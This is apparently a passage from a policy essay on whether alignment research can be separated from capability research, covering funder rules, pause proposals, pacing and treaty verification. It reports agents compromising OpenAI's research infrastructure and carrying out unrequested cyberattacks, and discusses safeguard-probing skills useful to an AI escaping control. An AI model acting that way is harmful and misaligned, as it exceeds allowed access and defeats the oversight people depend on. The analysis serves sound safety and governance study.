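The defender's other argument applies even if some skill spreads. AI companies already put enormous effort into general skills such as coding and AI research, so a few outsiders who improve those skills by accident add almost nothing. If those outsiders avoid their most useful project for fear of side effects, the benefits they give up are probably much larger than the harm they prevent.

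Suppose 2,000 people work directly on general research skills, and five people spend a year on training data for philosophy. If a tenth of the five people's work carries over, they add as much to general skills as half a person would, which is 0.025% of a year's progress, or about two hours. Suppose also that a safer project would have been 20% less useful for alignment. Choosing it would lose one person-year of alignment research, or about 29 hours of work by a field of 300 people.

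These numbers favour the philosophy project, but they depend on how many effective competitors there are. If there are ten, as Steiner guesses, the same half-person speeds up progress by around 18 days, and the safer project looks much better. Speeding up AI by an hour may also do more or less harm than losing an hour of alignment work.

The critic thought the defenders' position was inconsistent. If outsiders can easily make models better at conceptual reasoning, which overlaps with general research skill, then it seems odd to claim that companies have already made all the easy improvements to general skill.

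The defender answered with the analogy of one of the last speakers of Ainu, an indigenous language of Japan, who wants language models to speak it well enough to debate ethics or prove a theorem. That person could probably make models much better at debating in Ainu, since companies have hardly tried. Although an Ainu debate has a lot in common with an English one, nobody would expect the Ainu speaker to make models much better at ethical debates in English, where companies have had far more data and far more reason to improve them.

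The analogy shows that the three claims can all be true, because a narrow skill can be easy to improve and still overlap with a general one that is hard to improve. It doesn't show that philosophy is such a skill. A model that learns Ainu mostly gains a new way to express what it already knows, whereas a model that learns to notice hidden assumptions could use that skill to plan experiments. The analogy fits the arithmetic mistakes in decision theory better than deep conceptual insight. It may also fit moral philosophy, where success doesn't depend on predicting anything, better than the philosophy of science.

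The defender of the opportunity-cost argument acknowledges that it applies only to skills companies are already working hard to develop. An alignment team that trained a model to find weaknesses in the safeguards around AI systems could have a large effect, because few others are trying to develop that skill and it would be useful to an AI trying to escape control. He considers this a much more serious risk than slightly faster progress in general research.

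### Each generation aligning the next

In the discussion under *What just happened?*, Marks described a plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next, slightly more capable one. People would only have to align the next model, rather than solve alignment for superintelligence in advance.

The reasoning resembles a mathematical proof by induction. The first AI system in the chain has to be aligned well enough to help honestly, and each system has to be able to align its successor. The second condition is easier to meet if each step in capability is small and developers take enough time. But smaller steps mean more steps, and so more opportunities to fail. If each generation has a 95% chance of aligning the next, a chain of ten steps has about a 60% chance of succeeding. Raising the chance at each step to 99% raises the overall chance to about 90%.

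Failures can be partial, so it may be more realistic to think about small errors. Suppose each new generation of models adds one unit of misalignment to what it inherits from the previous generation. If careful checking ensures that only 80% of a model's misalignment is passed on, the total never exceeds five units. If checking is poor and the inherited misalignment grows by 20% at each step, the total grows without limit.

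| Generation | Misalignment if each passes on 80% | Misalignment if each passes on 120% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 26.0 |

Ngo objected that nothing in such a plan shows how close it is to failing. In this example, a developer testing the second generation would have to distinguish 1.8 from 2.2 with tests that Anthropic itself considers very unreliable. The difference would be obvious by the tenth generation, but by then the models would be doing most of the testing. A developer whose last three models seemed fine could reasonably but wrongly expect the fourth to be fine too.

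Supporters can reply that misaligned models have so far often failed in visible ways, which gives developers a chance to react. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its controls. But this warning came only after the agents had caused harm, and developers could not tell from it how much worse the next failure might be. OpenAI says that it does not know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself without human help, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

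A pause of this kind may also gain less time than it appears to. On 7 August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased training on other models made up for about 85% of the fall. Developers who pause one model to check its alignment can therefore keep advancing capability on others, and the check may barely delay the next generation.

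## How funders, companies and pause plans draw the line

Funders and companies have to make some decisions before researchers agree on what alignment is. A grant officer has to accept or reject a proposal, a research manager has to decide what to publish, and a company that halts capability research has to tell each employee whether to keep working. Their rules for borderline projects are very different. For example, a team might want to train a model to judge answers that people cannot check, such as long research reports. This model could catch mistakes that would fool a human supervisor, but its judgments could also be used as the reward for training a more capable model.

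### Grants and prizes

The US National Science Foundation wrote one of the few explicit exclusions. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme ruled out proposals that would make systems safer mainly as a by-product of better scores on standard measures such as accuracy. The programme launched in 2023 with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

To apply this test to the judge, suppose a model answers 100 hard questions and gets 60 right. Of its 40 wrong answers, 20 convince a human reader. After training with the judge, it gets 80 right, and 10 of its 20 wrong answers are convincing. Convincing mistakes have halved only because all mistakes have halved, so the project fails the test. It would pass if the model still got 60 right but only 10 of its 40 mistakes were convincing.

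But reviewers have to decide before anyone has run the experiment. An applicant can promise fewer convincing mistakes, deliver only higher accuracy and still keep the grant. A funder could make this harder by requiring grantees to publish results for both.

Other funders rely more on a project's subject. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, offered $250,000 in its SafeBench competition for new benchmarks in robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical safety research listed 21 areas. UK AISI, which runs the Alignment Project, counts keeping AI under human oversight as alignment research, so the judge qualifies regardless of its effect on capability. A team that mainly wants a better training reward can truthfully say it is working on oversight.

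Classifying the same work by subject and by measurement can lead to opposite conclusions. A benchmark for the judge would need questions too hard for non-experts, so it would suit an oversight prize. But Ren and colleagues' correlation test would probably classify it as a capability benchmark, as it did GPQA. The science foundation's rule would admit a judge that greatly increased capability, as long as the safety benefit didn't come from that increase. The rule doesn't cover who else would use the result, which researchers at least have to think about when they fill in the 2022 questionnaire.

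Donors who have given up on separating alignment projects from capability research can instead fund efforts to slow AI down. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated that choice privately before publishing their final statements in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, and each persuaded the other on many points.

### Organisation charts and trade secrets

Inside a company, people often classify research by the name of the team doing it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which could presumably have done capability research too. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. Putting alignment research in a separate team therefore gives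 it little lasting protection, because managers can dissolve the team or change its task.

Publication rules can divide the same work differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which it publishes its safety innovations and other companies adopt them. But Marks has found that alignment work is harder to publish when it makes Anthropic's own models more valuable, so commercial secrecy tends to hold back the work that customers would pay most for.

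If an alignment team built a judge that made Claude better at legal research, Anthropic could keep it secret for the same reasons as a capability result. MIRI's secrecy aimed to stop everyone from using dangerous ideas, whereas Anthropic would continue using the judge itself. Secrecy would delay both the capability gain and the alignment benefit for rivals, and outside researchers could not check whether the judge worked. A company can still use such a project to recruit people who care about safety without breaking any rule.

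Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for a company in the lead, because it has more influence over the others, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

### Irving's pause

A company that wanted to stop capability research altogether would have to classify all its work at once. The idea got a lot of attention after Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, attacked what he saw as a growing consensus in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). "SURA" stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes the position, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if their rivals won't, and their employees should quit whether they work on capability or alignment, so the rule does not need to separate the two kinds of work.

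Three days later, on 3 November, Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped capability research. It could stop only the training runs for its most advanced models, or also stop small experiments aimed at capability. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and it resumes training if the pause does not lead others to pause.

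The company defines capability research for itself, using its existing teams and projects. It can then stop that research without first negotiating a definition with its competitors, and with less disruption to other work. Irving also wants the company to say it would like to strengthen the definition with other companies and governments, so that the definition gradually becomes compatible with what they do.

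Under this rule, work on the judge would probably continue if an oversight team was already building it, but might stop if a team that trained reasoning models was building it. Staff transfers create a larger loophole, because a capability researcher who moves to the oversight team can spend the pause improving the judge, and the company can use it as a source of rewards when training resumes. Product teams could also add better tools and prompts to existing models. Davidson and colleagues suggest in their review that this can be a cheap substitute for more training.

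The pause could still be useful, since much of the moved staff's work would probably advance capability less than what they did before, and their help could be valuable to alignment. But an outsider would need to see what people were working on, as well as which team they had joined, to know how much capability research had stopped.

A company might prefer to promise that it will pause if others do. Irving doesn't think such a promise is always easier to obtain than a pause. The company would have to commit to acting on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, and he thinks companies rarely act on such evidence. Under his own plan, the company avoids this problem at the start but faces it later, when it has to decide whether its pause has influenced anyone. A rival might reduce its training for unrelated reasons, or promise a pause and delay it for months.

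In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). But it warned that a unilateral slowdown could reduce safety if less cautious developers kept going. Ending a pause when others fail to join limits this risk but doesn't remove it, because the company that paused may not regain its lead.

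### Would alignment researchers have anything to do?

If the two kinds of research are as closely connected as Marks believes, stopping one might also hold back the other. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that they are almost inseparable, and cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study at the time, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional small experiments, and the essay considers their output poor.

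In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) partly agrees about the past. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive people in any significant way. Studying them to learn about powerful AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

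A pause now would leave researchers with those models, so the period before GPT-3 is a poor guide to what they would achieve. They could train the judge on hard questions, look for answers that deceive it and compare it with expert panels without building a larger model. But they could not find out whether it still worked on a system much more capable than any they had. Researchers would probably not run out of useful experiments during a six-month pause, but they might during one that lasted several decades.

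### Using up a lead

Alexander's first choice, "Plan A", is a global pause that he hopes would last for decades. He defends "Plan C" as a fallback in case governments never agree to one. Under Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously pause together once they are close to superintelligence. The pause lasts as long as their joint lead over the best company that doesn't share their concerns. They spend the pause on alignment, with the help of AI systems just short of superintelligence, and release what they hope is an aligned system just before the others catch up.

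This plan separates capability from alignment mainly by date. A team could use the judge to train better models and so lengthen the lead before the pause, then would use it to check alignment research during the pause. Almost any capability project at a safety-minded company can count as preparation, so the plan is very hard to violate before the final months.

How much alignment research can be done during a lead depends on how fast AI systems can do it. In Soares's model, the slowest pieces take people 25 years each. To finish them in a six-month lead, AI systems would have to work 50 times as fast as people, or 150 times as fast in a joint lead of two months.

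Building up the lead can also reduce the time available before the final pause. Suppose that faster capability research extends the pause from four months to six, but brings the dangerous systems six months closer. If AI researchers work at *s* times human speed during the pause, the company gains the equivalent of 2*s* months of research at human speed and loses six. The trade is worthwhile only if *s* is above three. If the pause grew by only two weeks, *s* would have to be above 12. This calculation assumes that people can trust the AI systems' work, which the judge was supposed to make possible.

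Alexander thinks that until about 2023 people worried about AI considered a global pause unlikely and mostly prepared for something like Plan C. The public reaction to ChatGPT then made Plan A seem more achievable, and he believes the community has now shifted too far towards it. He fears that SURA would sacrifice Plan C as a fallback for little or no improvement in the chance of a global pause. For example, if the most worried employees leave, the alignment teams that Plan C depends on may be weaker.

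### Mowshowitz and Buterin reply

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), another blogger who writes about AI, agrees in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people should prepare in case there is no global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he starts from the view that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He thinks extreme versions of SURA could harm Plan C. He expects reasonable versions to help it on balance, though he is unsure. He also thinks the world as a whole can prepare for both plans without every person or group doing so.

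Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan, despite its more careful tone, amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist plan to win the race. Both rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and so we should build it first. He draws on Alexander's own earlier writing, which said that people should prefer "asymmetric weapons", meaning ones that work better for those who are right. A sound argument is asymmetric in this sense, but violence is not, because it works just as well for those who are wrong. Racing ahead to be responsible later isn't asymmetric either, since any company that believes it is good can use the same strategy.

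Pace (2026), who strongly dislikes Alexander's position, includes his answer in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander says he still prefers a mutual pause that includes governments. His second choice is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment, though he accepts that they may fail to arrange one.

Buterin's objection is strongest here, because Plan C asks companies to accelerate now in return for a pause later. Nobody can force them to agree that they have reached the brink, and a company one month from a better model has an obvious reason to think it hasn't. Irving's company would at least stop before asking others for anything. The weakness is that it could resume as soon as it decided nobody had followed.

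### Waiting before using a new model

Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He instead proposes "pacing", which would give companies time to align and safeguard their models without halting training. His reasons for pacing include the growing use of AI to build better AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing would involve.

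One of Amodei's proposals would require a company that develops a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The rule would restrict how a model is used rather than which research teams may operate. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait and has separately delayed a pretraining run by six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A permanent 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively.

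The six-week delay to pretraining does much less. The group estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay and makes up most of the lost time. The same could happen under the narrower version of Irving's pause, which would also let small capability experiments continue. His pause would cover all of a company's frontier runs and might last longer, so it should have a larger effect, but stopping the experiments too would probably add to the delay.

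The rule is again hard to apply when a model is used as a judge. During the waiting period, a company could presumably use its new model to look for deception in existing models. But using it to score answers for training its successor would improve capabilities, even if the company called the training alignment. The rule also applies only to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, which gives a company reason to make many small improvements and claim that none is significant. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. They could check what the judge was scoring, but somebody would still have to tell them which uses were allowed.

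### Research limits in a treaty

MIRI's technical governance team has drafted an international agreement that relies much less on companies' own definitions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They think a US pause alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The coalition would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

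These limits would not catch the judge. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a judge with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about 4% of the amount that requires approval, if only the new training counts. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would finish that training in about 18 hours.

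Besides restricting computing power, the draft would therefore forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Taken literally, this includes alignment research that has either effect. Yet the halt is supposed to last until people have solved critical alignment problems, so the coalition would undermine its own purpose if it forbade everything that might advance AI.

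A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), suggests handling such cases by separating "banned" research from "controlled" research, which people may do under monitoring. It does not specify which work belongs in each category. If the coalition put the judge in the controlled category, the team might have to register its plan, admit inspectors and submit its results for review before publishing them. Inspectors could also test the team's models for unexplained gains in capability, which would reveal some projects that had grown beyond their registered purpose.

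A team that didn't register would be hard to find. Scher cites research showing that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and a team that wanted to test its judge on a frontier model would need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

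Much of the treaty's effect would come from people obeying it. Scher speculates that legal risk and stigma would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. They could also reduce alignment research. A scientist who might go to prison for building the wrong kind of AI judge has good reason to choose another subject. An unclear boundary would therefore discourage the most cautious people while secret projects continued.

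Inspectors would also need help reading the code and experiment records of large research organisations. Scher suggests using AI to flag restricted work, such as code that "implements a novel training algorithm". But that description could also fit a new way of making models honest. The reviewing system would have to tell the difference, resist attempts to trick it and not sabotage the inspection. Building it would require AI that can reliably judge work too extensive for people to check, so the coalition would have to permit some of the research that is suspect under its own rules.
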